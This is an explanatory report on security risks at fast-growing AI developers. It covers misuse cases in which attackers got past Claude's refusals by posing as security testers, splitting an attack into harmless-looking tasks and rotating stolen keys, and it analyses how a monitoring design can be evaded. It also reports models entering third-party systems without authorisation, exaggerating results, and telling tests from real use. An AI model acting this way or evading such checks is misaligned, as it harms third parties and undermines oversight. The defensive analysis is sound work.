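# Security Risks of Fast-Growing Frontier AI Developers and Their Enterprise Products

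## How growth exposes an AI developer and its customers

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, are two of the best known. Both sell their models to businesses and have grown very fast.

A fast-growing AI developer creates several kinds of security risk. People can buy access to a model and use it to do harm. Rivals or governments can try to copy or steal the model. The developer's own systems can break into other people's computers, and outsiders can trick a model that a customer uses in its business. Growth tends to make all of these risks harder to control, but it also brings in money that pays for defenses, so it isn't obvious in advance whether growth raises or lowers the overall risk.

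### What the developer sells and where it sits

Training a model produces a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how the model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model without its developer. Although training takes a vast amount of computing, the weights are as easy to copy as any other very large file. Developers therefore tend to keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell only the models' answers.

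Much of that business runs through an API (application programming interface), the paid connection through which a customer's software sends requests to a model on someone else's computers. For example, an insurer that wants summaries of claims letters has a program that puts a letter and an instruction into a message, adds a secret key that identifies the insurer's account, and sends the message to the developer. The developer's servers check the key and may run the text through an automatic filter for dangerous requests. The text then goes to a machine with the weights loaded in the memory of its chips, which compute an answer a fragment at a time. A second filter may inspect the answer before it goes back to the insurer, and the developer adds a small charge to the insurer's bill. The weights stay in place throughout, but the claims letter leaves the insurer's premises, which is why customers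 care so much about what the developer keeps.

A customer can also buy access to the same model through a cloud provider such as Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The customer's requests then go through the provider's systems, and the provider may know more about the customer than the developer does.

A developer seldom owns all the machines that run its models. Anthropic uses chips from Amazon, Google, Nvidia and AMD and manages them as a single pool, according to CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* (2026). It rents much of this capacity from the big cloud companies and from smaller ones such as Nscale and Lambda, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast* (2026). A developer has to put a working copy of a model's weights in each data center that serves the model to customers,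 so adding capacity usually means putting more copies in more buildings, some of which belong to other firms.

Misuse means a person using a model with the intent to do harm, not harm the model does unasked. Safeguards are the measures that stop a deployed model from helping with harm: refusals the developer trains into the model, filters on requests and answers, account checks, and monitoring of how customers use the service.

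### What an agent adds

A chatbot's bad answer does little damage until a person acts on it, whereas an agent acts on its own output. An agent is a model that uses tools, such as a browser, a program that runs code, or company accounts, to work through many steps toward a goal. The model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. This loop can repeat hundreds of times. An employee could approve every step, but then the agent would save the employee little time.

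To be useful inside a business, an agent also needs credentials, meaning the passwords or keys that let it read a mailbox or change a database. A mistaken or hijacked agent can do anything those credentials permit. Anthropic told prospective investors that agents can work for hours or days and could delete data, break into other systems or complete payments "before effective intervention is possible", as quoted in NDTV's *Bioweapons, Blackmail, Risks To Humanity In Anthropic's Pre-IPO Warning*. In the same document for investors, Anthropic disclosed that four of its models had broken into other parties' systems, and that one of them had gained administrator access, changed settings and read an individual's private information.

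### How fast the two companies have grown

The best figures for Anthropic come from the prospectus it filed in October 2026, before selling shares to the public, and from an amendment a week later. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* (2026) gives the numbers up to June, and Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026) gives those up to September. American securities rules require audited accounts for full years in a prospectus but allow unaudited figures for part of a year, so only the 2024 and 2025 revenue should count as audited. The half-year figure, which people quote most, is best described as "as filed". The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) makes clear that the regulator does not vouch for any of these figures.

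OpenAI was still a private company in November 2026, and its figures are less certain. Most are annualized revenue, which projects sales from a short recent period over a year. Financial Express' *OpenAI’s annualised revenue crosses $40 billion as AI growth accelerates* reports one statement by OpenAI's finance chief and one estimate from unnamed people. Investors estimated $70 billion for September by applying the 70% growth OpenAI had told them about to an August figure of $40 billion. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) put the real figure near $50 billion and traced the error to investors who had applied Anthropic's way of counting revenue to OpenAI. The quarterly figure comes from a single unnamed source in a Bloomberg story, republished as The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).

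| Company and period | Revenue | Standing of the figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024 | $386 million | Full year, audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.59 billion | Full year, audited | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | As filed, part-year | Financial Express |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | As filed, part-year | Financial Express |
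| OpenAI, end of 2025 | over $20 billion, annualized | Company statement, unaudited | Financial Express |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | over $40 billion, annualized | Unnamed sources | Financial Express |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | about $50 billion, annualized | Press report | Business Today |
| OpenAI, third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | One unnamed source | The Straits Times |

Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $47 billion in May 2026 and $65 billion at the end of July, according to Hindustan Times (2026). The July figure roughly matches the filing, since four times the third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. But Anthropic's quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from more than 140% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third, which was roughly OpenAI's growth rate that quarter.

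The number of customers matters more for security than revenue does. In September 2026 Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who had each brought in at least $100,000 over the previous year, up from about 950 twelve months earlier. This count includes "prosumers", individuals who buy heavily for their own work (Rijo, *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, 2026). The group is still mainly corporate, and it includes more than half of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue (Financial Express, *Anthropic IPO prospectus*, 2026). OpenAI claims more than two million business customers of all sizes, twice as many as a year before.

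### How growth widens exposure

Screening is the simplest case. The number of harmful requests that get through is the number of requests, times the share that are harmful, times the share of those that the safeguards miss. Suppose a developer handles a million requests, one in ten thousand is harmful, and the safeguards miss one harmful request in a hundred. One gets through. If requests grow to thirteen million and both rates stay the same, thirteen get through. To keep the number at one, the developer would have to cut its miss rate by a factor of thirteen. Thirteenfold is about how much Anthropic's trailing twelve-month revenue grew in the year to September 2026, though revenue is only a rough proxy for traffic.

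The assumption that the safeguards stay equally good may also be too optimistic. Anthropic conceded to investors that its customer identity checks vary by sales channel and that its filters may be outdated or accidentally switched off, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Adding sales channels quickly therefore also makes a company's checks more uneven.

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026, some 170% more than a year earlier, so well over half had been there for less than a year. It warned that spies might apply for jobs under false identities and that outsiders might put pressure on existing staff, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The business grew far faster than the workforce. Over the same year, Anthropic went from roughly one large customer for every two employees to more than two for each employee. This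 ratio doesn't prove neglect, because software does much of the screening and monitoring, but it does show how much now depends on that software.

A growing developer adds suppliers as well as staff. Anthropic has signed purchase and lease commitments of about $895 billion, nearly all for computing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply part of that computing and also build or sell competing models. Firms with a commercial interest in Claude's abilities therefore run some of the buildings that store Claude's weights, though this does not imply that they would steal them.

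Existing customers also connect more of their own systems. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900%, meaning that customers from a year earlier now spend around nine times as much. The share of large customers who use both its API platform and at least one of its ready-made applications rose from around 30% at the end of 2025 to more than 50% in the third quarter of 2026. Spending is an imperfect measure of access, but a company that spends nine times as much on Claude has very probably given it access to more mailboxes and code repositories, each of which an attacker might reach through Claude.

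AI developers have also become more valuable targets for theft. The stock market valued Anthropic at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading, 19 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Much of that value depends on model weights, which a thief could in principle steal by copying a file.

Lack of time is the exposure hardest to fix with money. Anthropic warned that new models could arrive faster than it can evaluate and safeguard them, partly because its models now help build their successors (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, an independent commentary on the prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets this use of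 models to build new ones as the core of the business plan and notes Anthropic's claim that it will lose to rivals without it. Tests are also becoming less reliable. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous abilities can go unnoticed before release.

### What growth pays for

A fairly strong counterargument is that a large developer is safer than a small one. Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in September 2026, and its share sale raised about $79 billion more. That much money lets a company hire experienced security staff, pay outsiders to attack its systems and build hardware protections that a small firm could never afford. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said on the day of the listing that having stronger finances "only strengthens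 our resolve to do the right thing". He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the argument about resources doesn't depend on his motives.

Wide use also lets a developer see more attacks. Requests pass through computers it controls or rents, so it can spot patterns across thousands of accounts that no single victim could see. When it improves a filter after one attack, the change can protect every customer. Bengio and colleagues rely on security analyses by AI companies for their finding that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in real cyberattacks. The companies are well placed to see this activity, but relying on them weakens the public evidence, because outsiders can't easily check what the companies missed or chose not to publish.

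Money reduces some of these risks more than others. Guarding weights mostly means controlling a limited number of machines and people, and a bigger budget helps a good deal with that. Screening gets harder with every new account, so spending on it has to grow just to keep the number of failures level. Money can pay for testers and computers to evaluate a new model, but it can't add months to the schedule if a rival is about to release its own.

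Growth also brings in revenue that the developer has already committed to spend. Anthropic charges mainly by use, while much of its computing bill is fixed, and about $70 billion of its commitments fall due within a year of September 2026. When a developer in this position withdraws a model or turns customers away, it loses revenue but must still pay its fixed computing costs.

### Four routes to harm

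Bengio and colleagues divide the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects. For the security of a developer and its customers, it is more practical to divide risks by who does the damage and what they need in order to do it.

Anyone with an account, whether their own or stolen, can misuse the model if they find a way past its safeguards. Developers have trouble detecting this misuse because a criminal looking for a flaw in a company's software may send nearly the same requests as an employee trying to fix it. Tightening the safeguards to stop more criminals therefore also frustrates more employees.

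Someone can copy or steal the model. A rival can send it a very large number of questions through the API and train its own model on the answers. This practice, called distillation, transfers some of the original model's abilities. A thief who takes the model's weights gets all of its abilities and avoids most of the other defenses, because the filters, account checks and monitoring run on the developer's systems. The model's trained refusals are part of the weights, but someone who has the weights can weaken those refusals with further training.

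A developer's own agents can do damage even when no criminal is involved. Developers give agents difficult tasks in training and testing, and an agent may enter systems without authorization while pursuing a task. Anthropic has reported that its models took unintended actions on outside websites, including some run by federal, state and local government bodies, according to National Herald's *Anthropic posts $80.7 billion first-half loss, largely from accounting charges* (2026). The victims may not be customers or even know about the test.

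An attacker can also turn a customer's AI assistant against that customer by hiding instructions in emails, documents or web pages that the assistant reads. Security researchers call this prompt injection. If the assistant follows the instructions as though they came from its user, the attacker can use whatever access the customer gave the assistant. The attacker needs no account with the developer, so the developer's account screening doesn't prevent the attack. The damage depends largely on what the customer allowed the assistant to open, send and delete.

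## Attackers who used Claude to break into organizations

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic discovered that attackers were using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into organizations' computers. The company spent ten days investigating the extent of the operation, banned the accounts it identified, and disclosed the attacks in November. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes them to a Chinese state-sponsored group that the company calls GTG-1002 (GTG stands for "Generative Threat Group"). The group targeted about 30 organizations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful break-ins, and VentureBeat put the number at four.

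### How GTG-1002 divided the work

The attackers controlled Claude through a program they built. After a person entered a target, the program split the attack into small technical tasks and gave them to separate instances of Claude. Using mostly ordinary, freely available security-testing tools, Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by intelligence value. To get past Claude's trained refusals, the attackers posed as employees of legitimate security firms testing a client's defenses.

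People stepped in to decide when to move from looking around to breaking in, whether to use stolen passwords to go deeper, and what data to take. In one example from Anthropic, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. In a shorter summary of the case, Anthropic estimated that each campaign needed perhaps four to six such decisions.

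Anthropic's best-known claim is that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of the requests, which peaked at several per second, too fast for a person to type. But the figure doesn't account for how difficult each part of the work was. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, said that building the framework was the hardest part and that people had done it, according to CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. He thought the same campaign would have taken a team of about ten people without AI. So the case is better evidence for AI greatly increasing what skilled attackers can do than for AI replacing them.

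Claude also made mistakes that slowed the attackers down. It exaggerated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as important discoveries. The operators therefore had to check its results, and Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

The role-play worked for a while, but the sustained activity eventually triggered Anthropic's detection systems. The company didn't explain which signals exposed the accounts or how long the group had been active by then. Afterwards, it improved its filters for cyber misuse and began prototyping systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

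### Doubts about the 2025 report

Security researchers soon complained that they couldn't check any of this. A report on a break-in normally includes indicators of compromise, which are internet addresses, file fingerprints and other traces that help defenders look for the same intruder in their own networks. Anthropic published none, which *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* treats as the main omission. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, added that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Jen Easterly, a former director of the American government's cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for coming forward but wanted to know which tasks AI had accelerated compared with standard tools, and how often people had to intervene.

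Klein replied to CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. That helps those partners, but everyone else still has to take Anthropic's word. It was possible to publish more. As The Stack pointed out, the security firm Volexity had released technical indicators a month earlier along with its conclusion that a suspected China-linked group was using language models.

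The attribution to China also rests on evidence that outsiders have mostly not seen. Klein cited overlaps with the infrastructure and behavior of earlier Chinese state groups, and targets that fitted the goals of China's Ministry of State Security. The operators also worked office hours, took weekends off and seemed to stop for a Chinese holiday. China's Foreign Ministry called the charge an "accusation made without evidence", according to The Debrief. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, found it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose a closely monitored American model when they could use a private one. She speculated that they wanted Washington to notice.

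Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Anthropic of frightening people with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open models out of existence. He had a stake too, since Meta gave away the weights of its own models. Anthropic benefits from looking both powerful and responsible, although disclosing that spies have used its product could also put off customers. Anthropic's basic account is quite plausible, because researchers at New York University had already used a similar framework to automate much of a ransomware attack. The 80 to 90% figure deserves less confidence, since nobody outside Anthropic has checked it against the logs.

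### Why harmless-looking pieces get through

Breaking the attack into small jobs saved labor and also hid its purpose from Claude. Each job looked legitimate on its own, so Claude helped with it.

A filter that judges one request at a time has to treat an attacker and an honest security engineer alike if they send the same words. Suppose a break-in needs ten requests, all of a kind that engineers send every day, and the filter blocks 1% of such requests. All ten of the attacker's requests will then get through about 90% of the time (0.99¹⁰). To stop half of these attacks, the filter would have to refuse nearly 7% of the engineers' requests, and the attacker could still reword a refused request and try again.

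*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) explains that a more accurate filter can't solve this problem if it still checks only the current request. The developer has to keep a history of requests and judge them together. An account that maps a company's network, tests passwords there and then sorts the company's databases by intelligence value is much more suspicious than an account that does only one of those things.

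Checking each account's request history can miss an attacker who splits an attack across several accounts, so that no single history looks bad. If the developer pools requests from different accounts to catch this, harmless requests from unrelated customers may together resemble an attack, and the developer will block innocent customers. It can largely avoid this if honest requests tend to come in familiar combinations and attacks come in new ones. But if honest requests also come in new combinations that look just like the attacker's, stronger protection inevitably means more false blocks. Keeping histories also conflicts with contracts under which the developer retains no customer data, a problem Anthropic hopes to ease with its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards.

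### The 2026 operation against fifty organizations

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable cases, so they aren't typical. The attackers used the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude, and Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its stronger Fable and Mythos models. In a separate study, Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026.

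GTG-10007, an espionage operation against roughly 50 organizations, is the case most like GTG-1002. Its operators spoke Chinese and probably lived in Changsha, in Hunan province. Two were undergraduates at a university in the province, and one was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at a Chinese security company.

GTG-10007 ran agent swarms, in which a lead agent divided the work of exploring a target and exploiting access to it among many subagents that worked at the same time. The operators also saved target lists, stolen passwords and keys, progress and standing instructions in files. An agent starting a new session could load those files and continue with everything that earlier sessions had stolen. Thirteen other agents collected public military and government material on a schedule, without human supervision.

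The group also used Claude to search for zero-days, which are flaws that software makers don't yet know about. It found several in a major product that companies install to detect intruders, and confirmed them in its own lab. A continuous search of network equipment produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in one month.

Anthropic describes three victims in some detail. The attackers took student data from an education-technology company, got into a retailer's live systems, and retrieved names, phone numbers and home addresses from a Southeast Asian government agency. Yet Anthropic also writes that the group limited its hands-on efforts to victims inside China. Both statements can be true only if automated workflows took the agency's records without a person operating them, which Anthropic doesn't say explicitly. It also gives no total for successful break-ins, so "fifty organizations"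 should be read as fifty targets.

### What had changed since 2025

GTG-1002's framework could already resume a campaign over several days, so memory between sessions wasn't new. The bigger change was who could run such an operation. Klein recalled that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from a chatbot. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who was using Claude Code for large-scale extortion by that summer, but people still directed the attack closely. A year later the method GTG-1002 had used was available to criminals and lone activists, partly because anyone can now download a ready-made attack framework. The other main break-in cases in the September 2026 report show the range of attackers.

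| Operation | Who ran it, according to Anthropic | Reported reach |
|---|---|---|
| GTG-20006 | Russian-speaking spies, apparently linked to the state | More than 20 organizations targeted, email taken from at least 8 |
| GTG-50014 | Suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, an extortion collective | Data on about 200 customers of a single breached software supplier, among other victims |
| GTG-50020 | Russian-speaking criminals | About 30 AI companies attacked in roughly four days |
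| GTG-50029 | One French-speaking political activist | 42 targets, at least 14 of them entered |

Attackers had also become faster. In one ShinyHunters case, they went from a single stolen access token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. The Russian group had agents check whether security products detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until it was no longer detected. This tactic weakens defenses that rely on recognizing known files.

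The French-speaking activist worked for a month using only API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, rotating among them so that the malicious requests blended in with the owners' normal traffic. This makes the problem of histories worse, because the attacker's requests appear in an honest customer's record. The customer also pays for them.

People still picked the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. The attackers mostly relied on stolen passwords, unpatched systems and deceptive emails, which defenders know well. Anthropic warns against treating autonomy as a measure of harm, since a person directed every step in several of the most serious break-ins.

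This time Anthropic published indicators of compromise for several of the operations, which answers part of the earlier criticism. Microsoft had described the Russian group's method of theft and malware delivery in July 2026, under the name CaptiveCrunch. This gives some outside support for Anthropic's account of the method, but not for its account of what Claude did.

### What OpenAI and Google found

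A month before the GTG-1002 disclosure, OpenAI (2025) wrote that attackers were adding AI to old methods to move faster, and not gaining new offensive abilities from its models. Its 2026 reports contain little that resembles GTG-1002. Scams and covert influence campaigns make up most of the case studies in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), and OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) includes another influence campaign, which used invented American and Chinese immigrant personas. This could be because fewer intruders use ChatGPT, or because OpenAI catches or publishes different cases, but the reports don't show which.

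Google's findings come closer to Anthropic's. Its *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published in May, describes the first zero-day attack code that Google believes criminals developed with AI. It bases this partly on the style of the code, which was full of textbook explanations and included an invented severity score. Google thinks it may have stopped the criminals before they used the code on a large scale.

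In November 2026 Google described a system called exploit_agent, which it had found on an exposed test server alongside stolen data. The system compares the code of popular web applications before and after a security fix to identify the flaw, then attacks sites that haven't installed the fix. Google had never before seen attackers automate both finding and exploiting flaws with no human involvement, according to NTN24's *Google lanza preocupante advertencia sobre la IA en manos de ciberdelincuentes*. The headline of Otto (2026), *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, goes a little further, although somebody still had to build the system, supply its access keys and point it at French websites.

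John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat group, said that most attackers still go after known, unfixed flaws, only faster and on a larger scale (Hindustan Times' *Threat actors using AI to mount cyberattacks, often without human help*). Google has a commercial interest in these findings, which it presented in *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) together with a defensive product that runs on its Gemini models. The FBI has no such interest, and its warning in the same month partly supports the findings. It said that criminals had been using ARTEX, a free AI attack framework, since at least August, and that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill run complex attacks on many targets at once (ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026)).

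### What the attackers could have done without Claude

Uplift means how much more a person can do with a model than with the other tools available. Anthropic measures it by comparing an attack that uses AI with one that doesn't, and Klein's ten-person estimate is based on the same comparison. This is a sensible way to judge how much AI has changed the threat to victims. But it doesn't show how much difference Claude made, because an attacker who lost access to Claude would probably switch to another model.

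These attackers would have had alternatives. GTG-1002 relied on common tools, and Anthropic thought the case probably reflected how attackers use all the leading models, although it could see only how they used Claude. Google doesn't believe the criminals it caught in May used Gemini, which suggests they got what they needed elsewhere. According to NTN24, exploit_agent connects to several models, including some that run on machines the attackers control. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different models at different stages of the same operation.

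On the other hand, attackers went to a lot of trouble to get Claude. Criminals stole customers' keys and sold them through brokers, and GTG-50020 tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic hadn't released yet, but all of them failed. People don't usually work that hard for something if a free substitute is just as good. But a stolen key also gives the thief free computing and makes the attack look like the victim's own activity, so the model's quality isn't the only attraction.

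Losing Claude would therefore probably have slowed most of these attackers without stopping them. The loss would matter most for finding new flaws, where a stronger model should help a lot, and least for routine work such as testing stolen passwords. This is a judgment; a proper test would give a weaker model the same framework and targets and compare the results, but Anthropic's 2025 report includes no such test.

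Extra time still helps defenders, especially while open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, lag behind the best private ones. But a ban can also push an attacker to run a model locally, where no developer can see the requests or close the account.

### Biology, where the evidence is weaker

Attackers have used AI in real break-ins and taken real data. The public evidence on biological weapons is much thinner. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had blocked research that could have supported such weapons, according to WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI*, but blocking a request doesn't show what the person could have done with the answer. An AI agent can also carry out most of a cyberattack itself because the work happens on computers, whereas in biology somebody still has to handle the cells and equipment.

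In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 to work through laboratory tasks that model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

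The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), not a significant difference. People with AI did better at growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3%, but this also fell just short of significance. They also tended to get further through the steps of each task. In an unplanned analysis that pooled the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data fit anything from a moderate handicap to a substantial benefit.

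Both groups of participants rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the group with AI came to think less of it over the eight weeks. The models often gave wrong answers about which genetic sequences and materials to use. Experts might spot such errors where beginners may not, so the result can't be applied to trained biologists.

The trial doesn't rule out that AI helps beginners. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers also provided a stocked laboratory and tested the steps separately, so the trial didn't measure whether anyone could obtain the materials or carry out a whole project. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and Sentinel Bio helped fund the work. Each had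 a representative on the advisory board, but neither had authority over the design.

The models ran without automatic safety filters, so blocked answers don't explain the weak result. But the models dated from mid-2025. Later ones may be better at the sequence work that many participants failed at, and beginners may get better at using them. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate.

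## Watching for misuse without keeping customers' data

An attacker can split an attack into requests that each look harmless, and a developer can recognize the attack only if it keeps the requests long enough to compare them. But many banks, law firms and other regulated businesses want to use AI only under zero data retention, a contract term under which the developer doesn't keep a customer's requests or the model's answers. Automatic filters can then check each exchange only as it happens.

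These customers have practical reasons for not wanting a developer to keep their data. A bank that lets another company store its conversations has to notify its own customers, update contracts and satisfy internal rules on storage and audits, according to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Rules also limit who may see some material, such as privileged legal documents and drug-safety reports. A developer's promise to handle such material carefully doesn't help much if the rules don't allow its staff to look at it.

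### The 30-day rule for Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention on its most capable models, Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, with extra safeguards so that Anthropic can sell it more widely. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, business customers had to accept a 30-day record of all their inputs and outputs on these models, whichever cloud they used. They could keep zero retention on Anthropic's other models. Nothing changed for consumers, whose conversations Anthropic already kept.

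One of Anthropic's reasons for storing conversations was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Hundreds of attempts in a row stand out, even if a single one might not. By default, Anthropic's staff couldn't read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one when, for example, the automatic systems flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded each access.

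This is a good argument for keeping data for a while, but not for 30 days in particular. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never claimed to need exactly 30 days.

Anthropic wrote that the policy would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't adopt a similar one, as quoted by Metz in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. OpenAI didn't adopt one. Regulated companies understood the security argument but still couldn't use the models, according to Help Net Security.

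Mowshowitz says the October prospectus covers the problem on page 49, and he counts it among the reasons for Anthropic's slower third quarter. He also lists customers' dislike of several Opus models, the strength of OpenAI's Astra model and a possible seasonal dip. This is his own interpretation, and he doesn't try to separate the causes, so we can't tell from it how many sales Anthropic lost because of the retention rule.

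Anthropic's next step is better evidence that the loss mattered. On 1 September, twelve weeks after the rule took effect, it announced a replacement called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) and promised eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until EFS was ready. The EFS public beta opened on 23 November. By its own argument, Anthropic seems to have accepted that it might not detect some misuse at these customers for up to twelve weeks so that they could use its best models.

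### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

EFS keeps the 30-day record but moves it to the customer's own cloud account. A bank, for example, would set up storage with Amazon or Google, decide who may access it, turn on audit logs and create its own encryption keys. Its employees and agents would then use Claude as before. The system transfers their requests and Claude's answers to the bank's storage and promptly deletes the temporary copies. The encrypted records can also include the model's reasoning, according to Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026).

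Metz reports that Anthropic's software then runs occasional 15-minute scans of the stored conversations. It looks for patterns across a rolling period, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs that someone is using a stolen key. It also looks for agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a flaw to get into an internal database. The software has to read the text, so the bank must still trust it with the contents. Anthropic promises that no person at Anthropic or the cloud provider can review the conversations, and that nobody will use them to train models or filters.

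When the software finds a suspicious pattern, it creates a report called a Safety Case, which gives the type of harm, the status of the case and the identifiers of the flagged conversations, but not their text. According to *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026), the bank's security team reviews those conversations and reports back to Anthropic. Anthropic receives an alert and some metadata about the monitoring, but not the requests and answers themselves. Anthropic gives the operation against about 50 organizations as an example of a pattern that EFS should help to catch.

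It isn't entirely clear how the security team reads a flagged conversation. Exame reports that EFS stores the safety records in a protected format that the customer's staff can't read directly. The team may therefore have to look up the identifiers in separate logs that the customer keeps. If so, a customer without such logs would learn that a conversation looked like credential theft but not what anyone had written in it.

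The beta works with Claude bought directly from Anthropic or through Amazon Bedrock, Google Cloud or Anthropic's platform on Amazon Web Services. Support for Microsoft Foundry will come later, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). EFS is free, but customers pay their cloud provider for storage. On Anthropic's own platform, EFS covers requests through the Messages API, the standard way for software to send Claude a conversation. Its terms don't automatically extend to uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or sessions in Anthropic's Managed Agents service.

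More than 100 customers advised Anthropic on the design, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe evaluated EFS in private testing. Help Net Security cautions that the advisers were large buyers who chose to take part, so their views may not represent the market. The endorsements that Anthropic published are mostly about control over data, and none includes a figure for how many attacks the monitor detects. There is no known independent measurement either.

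### Where the design can fail

EFS probably works well against a single rogue employee, because the alert goes to a security team that knows the employee's job and can check whether anyone authorized the work. A reviewer at Anthropic would often have to guess. But if the whole company is a front for attackers, or the culprit works on the security team, the alert goes to the suspect. The GTG-1002 attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms. A front company in that business could give a plausible answer to every alert, and Anthropic couldn't check the answer against the conversation. Anthropic's main protection is to choose carefully who gets EFS. It restricts access to eligible organizations and warns on its *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards* page that applying doesn't guarantee a place.

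An honest company might also decide not to report a problem. If its agent has broken into a supplier's database, telling Anthropic could create legal trouble. Metz writes that the customer can decide how to respond to an alert, and Anthropic's September announcement sets no deadline for a reply. Anthropic also gets an alert, so the customer can't hide the case completely. Anthropic could ask questions or suspend the account, but it would have very little information, and most alerts may be false.

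Under the June rule, Anthropic's reviewers could read a flagged conversation, work out how the attack got past the filters and improve the filters for all customers. Under EFS, even when the customer cooperates, the reviewers can learn only what the customer chooses to explain, so what they learn from an attack on one bank may do less to protect the next.

An attacker who spreads the work over several companies is harder to catch. The French-speaking activist who rotated among stolen customer keys had the access to do this. Anthropic originally argued that it had to store data to compare activity across accounts. With EFS, the software can compare accounts within one company, but Anthropic's announcement describes no method for comparing conversations held by different companies. Anthropic could look for similar alerts from several customers, but an attacker who takes one ordinary-looking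 step at each company may not set off any.

Attackers can hide even more by using several developers' models, since each developer sees only its own part of the work. OpenAI has warned that attackers may switch models between stages. Spacing out the steps of an attack can also help them avoid detection. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic hasn't said how far back the rolling scan goes. If it goes back no more than 30 days, it will miss an attack when the steps that would reveal it are two months apart.

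### Why most alerts would be false

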